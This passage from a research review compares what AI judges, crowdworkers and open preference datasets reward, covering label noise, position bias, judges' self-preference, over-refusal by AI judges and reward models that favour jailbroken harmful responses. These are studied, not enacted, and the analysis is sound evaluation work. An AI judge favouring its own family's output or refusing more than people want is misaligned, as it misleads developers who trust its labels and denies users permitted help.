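| Is more concise | −0.256 | −0.265 | −0.315 | −0.268 |
| Has more bold or italic type | 0.168 | 0.155 | 0.165 | 0.140 |

If a tenth of GPT-4-Turbo's labels were reversed, it would come within 0.02 of the experts on four of the five traits. On the fifth, formal language, it would still be 0.03 above them. It may really reward formality more, although 0.03 is not far above the difference expected by chance.

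The experts look even more like noisier crowdworkers. Reversing 7.5% of the crowdworkers' labels would multiply each trait's value by 0.85, which brings all five within 0.02 of the expert values. Each trait counts for about 15% less with the experts, so the table gives little reason to think that they differ from crowdworkers in the relative weight they give these traits.

GPT-4-Turbo seems to give more weight to formality and bold text, relative to length, than crowdworkers do. Multiplying its column by a single factor can't bring it within 0.02 of the crowdworkers' column on both verbosity and formal language, because verbosity needs a factor of at least 0.92 and formal language needs one of at most 0.85. This is the best evidence in the table for a difference in taste, but the gaps are small and come from one set of AI labels.

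Labels can vary for reasons other than carelessness. Experts may be choosing by something that isn't on the list of traits, such as whether a claim is true, and their choices would then look random when only verbosity is measured. They may also disagree with each other. If a tenth of a group's labels come from people with the opposite taste, the average strength is the same as if everyone mislabeled a tenth of the pairs.

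Disagreement of this kind is common in MultiPref. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They read a small sample of the disagreements, each of which could have several causes, and found that verbosity played a part in 38%, formatting in 20%, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and errors in the responses in only 14%. So a good share of what the calculation treats as noise probably comes from people with settled but opposite tastes about length and formatting.

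MultiPref contains most of the data needed to tell these explanations apart. Each pair has two expert labels, so researchers could compare how often two experts agree with how often two crowdworkers do. If experts choose by correctness, they should agree more often than crowdworkers do, despite their lower trait strengths. If they are careless or have different tastes, they should agree less often.

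Calculating strengths for each annotator would then distinguish carelessness from divided tastes. With four labels per pair, the 227 annotators gave about 184 labels each on average. An individual's strength would have a standard error of up to 0.07, small enough to distinguish annotators who strongly favor long answers from those who strongly favor short ones.

Annotators also marked whether the better response was significantly or only slightly better. If the experts' extra variation occurs mostly on close calls, the gap between experts and crowdworkers should shrink in an analysis of only the clear preferences. Having the same person judge the same pair twice, some weeks apart, would also be useful, but it would require new labels.

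### Three newer judges on 27,734 pairs

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model. Wedgwood and colleagues also compared the labels of their three newer judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the original human labels on the same 27,734 pairs. Using the SAE features, which no language model chose in advance, they estimated each feature's win-rate change for people and for each judge, then highlighted the traits on which people and AI judges differed most.

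| What the response does | How the win-rate changes compare |
|---|---|
| Fulfills a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude is about 4 points below people; the other judges are close to people |
| Fulfills an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | Claude and GPT-5.1 are about 6 points below people |
| Takes a personal stance without AI disclaimers | Negative for Claude, unlike the other judges |
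| Focuses on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, not on flexibility or uncertainty | Positive for all three judges, negative for people |
| Frames a situation as growth, challenge and resilience, not in terms of emotion, empathy or spirituality | Negative for people and judges, but at least 7 points higher for people |

Label variation can shrink an effect but can't reverse it, so a difference in sign is stronger evidence than a difference in size. The result on concreteness is the strongest evidence that people and judges reward different things, because all three judges favor it and people penalize it. Claude's effect for disclaimers also has the opposite sign from the other two judges' effects. The last row, where the judges penalize talk of growth and resilience more than people do, is weaker evidence because people's labels may be noisier, which would bring their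 effect closer to zero.

There is reason to expect extra noise in these human labels, because Wedgwood and colleagues kept only the first exchange of each conversation. An Arena visitor who voted after several more exchanges may have been reacting to a later answer, which the AI judges never saw.

The judges' labels also contain noise, some of it from position. Although the order of the responses was random, Claude picked the second response 61.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5.1 and 52.1% for Gemini. If Claude takes the second response regardless of content in a share s of pairs and otherwise picks each position equally often, then 0.5 + s/2 = 0.612, so s is about 22%. This would make its measured effects about 22% smaller. If people's win-rate change for fulfilling sensitive requests were 18 points and Claude had the same preferences, Claude's measured change would be about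 14 points, so position alone could produce a four-point gap.

Shrinkage could not easily explain GPT-5.1's six-point gap on harmful requests, because by the same reasoning GPT-5.1's habit accounts for only about 6% of its choices. People's effect would have to be close to 100 points for shrinkage to produce the gap. If people reward fulfilling such requests, as Arena's voters do, noise in the human labels would also make the true gap larger than six points. The conclusion that AI judges favor refusals more than people do is therefore fairly secure for GPT-5.1 on harmful requests, but less so for Claude on requests that are only sensitive.

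Asking a judge about each pair twice, with the responses swapped, removes the effect of position. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with 50 open-weight models. On Arena pairs, the judges' average agreement with human votes rose from 56.6% to 61.6%.

The researchers also tested whether the judges' internal activations contained information that their answers didn't reflect, by training a small classifier on each judge's activations to predict the human label. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one, the judges' answers were right 45.6% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.6% of the time. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the classifier was still right 68.6% of the time. A judge that picks a polished wrong answer may therefore have contained the information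 needed to reject it, so its error is weak evidence about what it values.

But on Arena, the classifier reached only about 63%, hardly better than asking in both orders. Most of the remaining disagreement with Arena's voters must have another cause, such as real differences in taste or variation among the voters.

### Does GPT-5.1 favor OpenAI's responses?

By 2024, researchers had shown that AI judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own output. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

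Wedgwood and colleagues suspect that refusals explain part of the gap. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and the person did not, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active. A typical feature would be active in an eighth of cases, since on average about four of the 32 features are active for a pair. The explanation works only if the OpenAI response was usually the one that refused, and they don't say whether it was.

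Comparing GPT-5.1 with people is not enough to establish self-preference, because OpenAI's responses may have qualities that every AI judge favors more than people do. In that case, Claude and Gemini would also choose those responses more often than people do, and part of the 12 points would not be due to GPT-5.1 being an OpenAI model.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two. It used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) as both writers and judges, though no judge was given its own answers. Every judge compared the families' answers to 194 prompts in pairs, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

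The difference between the score a judge gives its own family's answers and the average score it gives other families' answers mostly reflects the quality of the answers, not the judge's bias. Across the four families, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with estimated answer quality. The Qwen judge gave its own family 0.620 and the others 0.460, which would suggest heavy bias, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497 and the others 0.501, which would suggest no bias, but Yi's answers were the weakest.

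The better measure holds the answers fixed and changes the judge:

| Answers from | Score from the same family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

By this measure the two families are equally biased. The average difference over all four families was 6.7 percentage points. Wedgwood and colleagues' data would allow the same calculation, because Claude and Gemini judged the same pairs as GPT-5.1. If those two chose OpenAI's responses 8 points more often than people did, for example, only 4 of GPT-5.1's 12 points would be specific to it.

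Much of the family effect may come from familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge and found that judges gave higher probability to text from their own family. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. They describe this as an association, not as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

Newer and larger judges seem to have a similar bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight also favored their own answers when they ranked on overall quality, without a list of criteria. The design can't show whether a judge favors its own answers in particular or a style that its whole family shares.

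Self-preference can distort the list of traits that a judge appears to reward. If GPT-5.1 favors responses from OpenAI's models because their wording is familiar, it will appear to reward every trait typical of those models. A simple check would be to leave out pairs that contain a response from the judge's own model family.

### Why GPT-5.1 and Reddit agree on only 30% of pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments from forums for academic and legal advice. It agreed with Reddit's voters on about 30% of the pairs, whereas people and judges agreed about 70% of the time on the main dataset.

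They conclude that Reddit users and GPT-5.1 have quite different tastes. On academic questions, the users seemed to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 seemed to prefer long, formal ones. On legal questions, the users rated automated comments that point to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them. The users also seemed to like advice to take matters into one's own hands. For a feature that favors clarifying facts and formal procedures over surveillance technology or lawsuits, GPT-5.1's win-rate change was about 16 points higher than the users'.

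The 30% agreement is strange, however, because a judge guessing at random between two options would agree with the voters half the time. Noisy votes can't explain the gap, since even purely random votes would give 50% agreement with any judge. With more than 10,000 pairs, sampling error is only about half a percentage point. GPT-5.1's choices must therefore be systematically opposed to the labels, and reversing them all would give about 70% agreement.

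The pairs come from a later version of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). Stanford reports that a model trained on the original version's labels predicts those labels with 72.8% accuracy across 18 forums. GPT-5.1 would have to be wrong about these votes almost as often as that model is right.

Reversed labels would easily explain this. In both versions of SHP, a label of 1 means that comment A, the first in the record, won. In Wedgwood and colleagues' formulas, the two responses are numbered 0 and 1, and a label of 1 means that response 1 won. If their code treated comment A as response 0 and comment B as response 1 without changing the labels, it would have reversed every human label. A true agreement of 70%, the same as on the main dataset, would then appear as 30%.

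This is a conjecture that nothing in the paper confirms. If it is right, every estimated preference of Reddit's users has the wrong sign. A 16-point gap between +8 for GPT-5.1 and −8 for the users, for example, would disappear. Each record includes the vote scores of both comments, so anyone with the data can easily check whether the comment marked as the winner has the higher score.

Other features of the labels could also lower agreement, though probably not this far. Comments posted early get more views and so more votes. According to SHP's documentation, the dataset therefore keeps only pairs in which the winner was posted later, but elsewhere the documentation gives the opposite rule, that the winner was written no later than the loser. Under the second rule, a quick short reply could beat a careful long one because it was posted earlier, and a judge that prefers long replies would often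 disagree with the label. Stanford also warns that Reddit's scores are public and that a high score attracts more votes.

Some of the disagreement may be real, since people on a legal forum may well value blunt advice that a cautious model avoids. But the Reddit results shouldn't count as evidence about how people and AI judges differ until someone has checked the labels.

### Using one language model to audit another

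In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions of the features, GPT-5 mini tested them, and another OpenAI model produced the embeddings. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three judges under study. An audit like this is partly circular, and how much that matters depends on which steps of the calculation use a language model.

The win-rate changes in this study depend on the features' numerical values, not their names, so a bad description from GPT-5.1 couldn't make a gap larger or smaller. It could make the gap misleading if it reflects a distinction that language models make and people don't. GPT-5 mini might then apply the description in the same way, and it would pass the test. People's apparent dislike of "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" is only as reliable as that description, so it would be worth having people read the pairs behind it.

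The risk is greater when a trait annotator's votes enter the calculation directly, as in Findeis and colleagues' toolkit. If the annotator's errors are unrelated to the labels, they shrink every labeler's trait strengths equally. But an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the annotator, such as assuming that a confident, neatly formatted answer is correct.

In a check on 100 Arena pairs, the trait annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with a person about which response was more factually correct only 61% of the time. As an example, suppose the person was right, and a crowdworker and an AI judge each choose the correct response 75% of the time.

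- If the crowdworker's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, the two match on 0.75 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 55.5% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.11.
- If the AI judge makes mistakes only on pairs where the annotator does too, they match on 61% + 25% = 86% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.72.

The AI judge would seem to value correctness more than six times as much as the crowdworker does, even though both choose the correct response equally often. Complete overlap is an extreme case, but partial overlap would create a smaller gap in the same direction.

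Findeis and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's preferences with a Google model, which at least avoids using one company's models on both sides. But the ten traits they checked against a person's judgment did not include formal language, where GPT-4-Turbo differs most clearly from people. If the two models share an idea of formality that people don't, that could explain some of the gap. For length and bold text, a short script that counts words and formatting marks can replace the Google model and avoid the problem.

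Language models seem to be adequate annotators when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 responses for a specific fault. The AI judge's agreement with them (a kappa of 0.71) was close to their agreement with each other (0.76). *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on a task where people agreed strongly (a kappa of 0.80), and 27 of them performed at a human level. Judging which response uses more headings is probably closer to these tasks than judging which response is better.

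Awuni and colleagues' method could also measure the circularity directly. Researchers would have models from several families mark the same traits, then compute each judge's strengths with each annotator. If GPT-5.1's strengths rise when an OpenAI model marks the traits, and Claude's and Gemini's don't, the difference would show how much the result depends on the choice of annotator.

### Do judges that agree with each other agree with people?

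The three judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' study agreed with each other on about 82% of pairs, and with people on about 70%. This looks like evidence that AI judges share a taste that people don't have, but noisy human labels could produce the same numbers. Suppose that for each pair there is one response that most people would prefer. Each judge picks it 90% of the time, a single person picks it 75% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Then

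two judges agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs;
a judge and a person agree on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%.

In this example the judges share no bias, and each predicts the majority's preference better than a single person's vote does. The example also implies that two people would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, a kappa of 0.25. This is plausible, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 among MultiPref's annotators and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several labels per pair, though they used a version of kappa that also accounts for the strength of each preference.

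Testing whether AI judges and people reward the same quality requires measuring agreement between judges, between people, and between judges and people. Suppose they all give noisy ratings of the same quality, and each judge's ratings have correlation a with it and each person's have correlation b. Then two judges correlate at a², two people at b², and a judge and a person at a × b, the geometric mean of the other two.

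*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer. The fourth column below is the geometric mean.

| What they scored | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person, if only noise differs | Judge with person, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
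| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.36 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.36 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.50 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, AI judges and people agreed far less than they would have if noise were the only source of disagreement. The judges must have shared something that the people did not. The shortfall is much smaller for task quality, which the raters could check against explicit requirements.

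Mukherjee and colleagues also collected choices between two answers to health questions. The judges agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.445, but with people at only 0.128. Each pair had only one human label, so agreement between people is unknown. But for noise alone to explain the gap, two people would have to agree with a kappa of roughly 0.04, barely better than chance. Some of the gap may be specific to Indian languages, in which judges could be weaker than in English.

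A legal study that seems to make the same point is less convincing. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), AI judges and people rated analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 is chance), and each judge correlated only weakly with the people's consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the judges are consistent with a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment. But when people agree with each other so little, noise alone would produce correlations about that weak. The people's scores were also within one point of each other at least 87% of the time, so their agreement score is probably low because the ratings barely varied.

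Adding more judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences about advertising in AI responses, found that its eight judges formed clusters, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreeing more with each other than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight predicted human choices less accurately than one small model, Qwen3-8B, that the researchers had trained on human preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that averaging more judges moved the scores toward what the judges had in common, not toward the human scores.

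An AI judge can also rank systems much as people do while rewarding different traits. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, using ten combinations of model, software and workflow. GPT-5.4's average scores for the ten combinations had a correlation of 0.958 with a ranking based on people's choices between pairs of slides. Yet people usually preferred the slides from a specialized workflow, while GPT-5.4 scored that workflow lower than a simpler one in three of five comparisons and the same in a fourth. The rubric it followed gave a quarter of the points to editability, and the specialized workflow's slides were harder to edit. The rankings were still similar because the differences between models were larger than those between workflows.

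## Comparing the preferences recorded in open datasets

Developers who use public preference data usually pick one dataset or combine several. They can't have different labelers judge the same pairs, so they have to compare what the existing labels reward. Movva and colleagues made this comparison for seven datasets by running their sparse autoencoder method on each one separately.

### Seven separate profiles

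The table shows the traits with the largest win-rate changes, in percentage points. It leaves out traits on which fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs differ. The brackets show the share of pairs that differ on the trait.

| Dataset | Responses win more often when they | Responses win less often when they |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | use headings, lists and bold type: +19 (45%); avoid lists of options or steps: +6 (22%) | refuse the request: −31 (16%); stay cautious and noncommittal: −21 (22%) |
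| Community Alignment | give concrete suggestions without ethical or social critique: +36 (24%); don't emphasize community ties: +20 (17%) | use prose instead of lists: −48 (16%); draft text without an outline or letter template: −35 (10%) |
| HH-RLHF | keep a neutral tone without profanity: +14 (11%); give no usable harmful advice: +14 (9%) | express uncertainty or deflect: −14 (23%); go along with violent or illegal requests: −14 (9%) |
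| PRISM | give an informative answer instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the prompt: +44 (23%); discuss religion neutrally: +9 (6%); keep a neutral, formal tone: +9 (10%) | decline to give an opinion on controversial topics: −14 (20%); express uncertainty instead of answering: −10 (12%) |
| Reddit | give concise, direct advice: +31 (19%); give a long explanation or personal anecdote: +29 (20%) | are brief and without substance: −12 (8%); explain in several detailed sentences: −10 (30%) |
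| PKU-SafeRLHF | read like a reflective essay: +10 (12%); give a definite answer instead of hedging or refusing: +9 (12%) | fulfill a harmful request: −34 (27%); advise on committing or hiding wrongdoing: −30 (19%) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | use coherent, fluent language: +43 (10%); answer the prompt directly: +41 (7%) | are short and minimal: −34 (42%); give only a yes, a no or a single label: −21 (12%) |

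The datasets differ most on requests that a cautious model would refuse. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which researchers built for safety training, fulfilling a harmful request is penalized about as much as refusing is on Arena. HH-RLHF leans the same way as PKU-SafeRLHF, though less strongly. The Tulu 3 mixture leans toward Arena, and responses that fulfill requests against content guidelines gain 10 points in it. Most of the mixture's labels come from an AI judge, so using AI labels doesn't guarantee a preference for refusals, even though the judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' study refused more readily than people.

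PRISM's participants wanted models to engage with contentious subjects. Responses lost 14 points for declining to give an opinion, but also lost 8 for asserting definite opinions instead of staying uncertain or neutral. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants liked balanced answers.

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers penalized uncertainty and preferred direct advice to clarifying questions by 7 points, probably because they wanted help. But a model could learn from these labels never to admit uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. Crowdworkers don't seem to have penalized every clarifying question, since responses with specific details, such as targeted clarifying questions, gained 6 points.

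In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 named traits predict the labels, by far the most of any dataset, compared with 7 of 22 in Arena. Smaller effects reach statistical significance in Community Alignment because it is the largest dataset, so this difference doesn't mean that Arena's voters are less particular.

The trait names also make these profiles hard to compare. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gains 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" loses 10. These two traits must differ in some way that their names don't capture. Traits from different datasets may also describe different things despite having nearly the same name, because they come from separate autoencoders.

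### The same traits in every dataset

In a second step, Movva and colleagues therefore picked 12 traits, such as "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice", that looked interesting and were general enough to appear in several datasets. They drew 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets and used a single annotator, GPT-5 mini, to mark which response in each pair showed each trait more. From these marks they estimated win-rate changes as before, leaving out any trait that occurred in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

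The traits and the trait annotator are the same for all five datasets, so a difference in sign can't come from the wording of a feature's name. But the annotator could be more accurate on one dataset than on another. For example, it may recognize jokes more easily in Reddit comments than in chatbot answers, which would shrink the estimated effect of humor in the chatbot data.

Movva and colleagues report that direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting are rewarded consistently across datasets. PRISM may be an exception for structure, since responses without lists or step-by-step instructions gained 5 points there. PRISM's 50-word limit leaves little to structure. Other traits changed sign:

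| Trait | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Informality had the largest effect of any trait on PRISM, and the effect was negative. The Tulu 3 mixture was not part of this second step, but its profile is closer to those of Reddit and Arena, since serious responses without humor lost 12 points.

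Preferences in Reddit and Arena are often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. This may be because Reddit and Arena labelers are volunteers who read or ask whatever interests them, while the other labelers were recruited to do a task and may have judged responses as they thought a serious evaluator should. The datasets differ in many other ways, though. Movva and colleagues also chose the 12 traits partly because they looked interesting, so the number of reversals among them is weak evidence of how often preferences conflict in general.

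Findeis and colleagues compared Arena and PRISM using their fixed list of traits and a different annotator. They also found that PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did, while both groups rewarded verbose and confident answers. Their comparison is further evidence of the difference in tone, although it uses much of the same data.

The two studies differ on how much formatting matters. Findeis and colleagues found that structured formatting had the highest strength of any trait on Arena, 0.17. Multiplying the win-rate change from Movva and colleagues (0.19) by its share of pairs (0.45) gives a comparable figure of about 0.09. Length probably explains part of the gap, since strength doesn't hold it fixed.

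How researchers form pairs also affects how strong the measured preferences are. For PRISM, the Feedback Forensics web app pairs each preferred response with one of the three rejected ones. Movva and colleagues instead compared the best-rated response with the worst-rated one, which should make preferences look stronger. The app also covers AlpacaEval, both halves of HH-RLHF and the preference data used to train the open model OLMo 2, but it marks these annotations as coming from an older version of the pipeline. Their preference strengths may therefore not be directly comparable with those for Arena or PRISM.

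### How the responses were generated

PRISM's responses differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in content. This is probably because the two datasets generated responses differently. PRISM sampled each response independently, at a high temperature, from one of 21 models, which differed in tone and in their rules about what to refuse. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four responses together and to make them reflect diverse values.

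Three of PRISM's 23 named features are about whether a response mentions that it comes from an AI or an assistant. None of Community Alignment's 31 named features, which include luxury, tradition, outdoor activities, technology and time management, are about that or about refusing.

Developers therefore can't learn from Community Alignment whether its annotators dislike refusals, and PRISM is a poor source for learning whether people want budget or luxury recommendations.

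These procedures differ in both the number of models and the instruction to vary the values, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed. In the training experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model learned the judge's values only from deliberately varied responses, which suggests that the instruction matters a great deal.

### What a reversed sign can't show

A reversed sign doesn't show that two groups of labelers have different tastes, because the prompts and the responses changed too.

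The difference on jokes could easily come from the responses themselves. People wrote the Reddit jokes for an audience they knew, while an early language model wrote the ones in HH-RLHF, and a crowdworker who rejected the model's joke may have found it unfunny. For refusals, the instructions may matter more. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to look for harm in one half of the data, whereas Arena's visitors judged answers to their own requests without instructions on what to look for. The same people might have voted differently in the two settings.

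Existing data would allow a better test, because Wedgwood and colleagues had the same three AI judges label pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. Researchers could estimate how each trait affects one judge's labels in each dataset. If GPT-5.1 also rewarded informality on Arena and penalized it on PRISM, the prompts and responses would be enough to produce the reversal. If its preference were the same on both, the human labelers or their instructions would be a more likely cause.

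### Sorting the data by a fixed list of values

In an earlier audit, *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) first searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for work on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories: information seeking; wisdom and knowledge; duty and accountability; civility and tolerance; empathy and helpfulness; well-being and peace; and justice and human and animal rights.

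Five researchers then assigned one of these values to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. To check consistency, all five first labeled the same 200 texts. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information seeking made up 37% of the labels, wisdom and knowledge 31%, and justice and rights 3%.

Obi and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. Its accuracy was about 80%, and people who checked 500 of its labels found 84% correct. The researchers ran it on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (questions and answers) and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (instructions and outputs).

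| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets lean toward values about the usefulness of information and neglect prosocial ones. This reasonably describes the content of the texts but is little evidence of what labelers reward. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected texts have almost identical distributions of values, so on this measure the crowdworkers showed little or no preference among those values.

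The method makes this result almost inevitable. The chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF are identical except for the last response, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. If it processed the beginning of each text, as such classifiers usually do, its input often contained only the part they share. The researchers' categories also depend heavily on what the user wants. They labeled a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as wisdom and knowledge, and a request for the nearest place to get a flu shot as information seeking.

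For the other two datasets, the audit didn't compare preferences. Obi and colleagues used only one of the two answers to each WebGPT question, whether or not it was the preferred one, and they included Alpaca GPT-4-LLM as single outputs. The differences between datasets in the table therefore come mostly from the questions. The smallest shares are also unreliable, because 0.04% of the 19,578 WebGPT texts is about eight texts, and the classifier probably got far more than that wrong.

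Unlike a method that discovers traits from the data, a fixed taxonomy can show that something is missing, because a category stays on the list even if almost no text falls into it. A sparse autoencoder that learns from differences between responses won't produce a feature for justice if the responses never differ on it, and nobody reading its output would notice the gap. The taxonomy also gives every dataset the same categories from the start, whereas Movva and colleagues needed a second step to do this.

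Like any fixed list, though, it can only find what its makers expected. The seven values could not have shown that Arena's voters like headings or that Community Alignment's annotators dislike prose. Giving each text a single value also hides most of the differences between two answers to the same question. The audit's more useful findings came from people reading the texts. They found, for example, that crowdworkers had chosen a response that answered a request to make society worse for women by proposing a mocking new name for them.

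The two approaches would be easy to combine. Researchers could keep the seven values but have a trait annotator mark which response in each pair expresses each value more. The share of pairs that differ on justice, for example, would then show whether a dataset can measure a preference for justice, and the preference labels would show whether the labelers had one.

### What mixing the datasets does to a reward model

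Developers often pool preference datasets for training. Some pairs then reward a joke or a refusal while others penalize it, and the reward model's input usually doesn't show which dataset a label came from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context: anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model. Other examples are the labeler's identity, mood and instructions.

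They proved what a reward model learns in this situation. Suppose there is a finite set A of possible responses, and p(a, b) is the probability, averaged over the hidden context, that a labeler prefers a to b. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of being preferred:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) × Σ p(a, b), summing over all b in A

Here |A| is the number of responses, and a response compared with itself counts as 1/2. By the theorem, a reward model fitted in the standard way, with the Bradley-Terry model and a small penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit, scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

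Suppose a mixture combines two datasets that contain labels for the same three responses to a borderline request: a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. In the first dataset, which supplies 60% of the labels, annotators rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. In the second, a safety dataset that supplies the other 40%, they rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. Each entry below is the share of labels in which annotators preferred the row's response to the column's.

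| | Full | Partial | Refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The full answer wins 60% of the votes against each of the other two responses, but the partial answer has the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks it first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model without the penalty gives scores of about 1.55 for the partial answer, 1.24 for the full answer and 0 for the refusal. The model would predict that the partial answer beats the full one 58% of the time, but it wins only 40% of the labeled comparisons between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which may not rank first an option that wins every head-to-head vote.

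Many people would be happy with the partial answer in this case. But the assistant's policy on such borderline requests depends partly on the size of each dataset and the procedure for generating responses, which a developer may have chosen for other reasons. If the first dataset supplies more than two thirds of the labels, the full answer ranks first. It also ranks first in the original 60/40 mixture if the refusal is not among the candidate responses, because 60% of the labels rank it above the partial answer.

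Borda count also ignores how much a preference matters to the people who hold it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from this information and 20% gain 10 units, including it helps by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels go against it.

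Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any deterministic method that learns only from comparisons will, in some cases, fail to rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data.

A standard reward model does rank responses by average value if the hidden context adds random variation to each response's value, independently and with the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition holds. Pooling datasets is therefore fairly safe when their labelers differ only in this way. The reversals between open datasets don't fit this case, because some datasets favor the same kinds of responses that others disfavor.

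The theorem describes an extreme case of mixing, in which the reward model cannot tell the datasets apart. Real reward models receive the prompt as input, and a Reddit question about a landlord looks unlike an attempt to provoke Anthropic's chatbot, so a model may learn to reward jokes in one setting and penalize them in the other. Conflicts should matter most for prompts that could have come from either source, and nobody in these studies measured how common those are. Voting theory also deals with a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce any number of responses and changes during training.

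Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They measured how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to trick a model into misbehaving) above a safe response, and how often it agreed with people about which of two responses was more helpful.

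| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixture kept most of the agreement on helpfulness but still favored the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Jailbroken responses are often more "helpful" than a refusal, so the two kinds of labels conflict on these prompts.

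Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. The range is wide where labels conflict. In one version of the method, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness half alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half, and 53% when it was trained on both. A developer could use such a drop to detect conflicting labels without knowing where each label came from.

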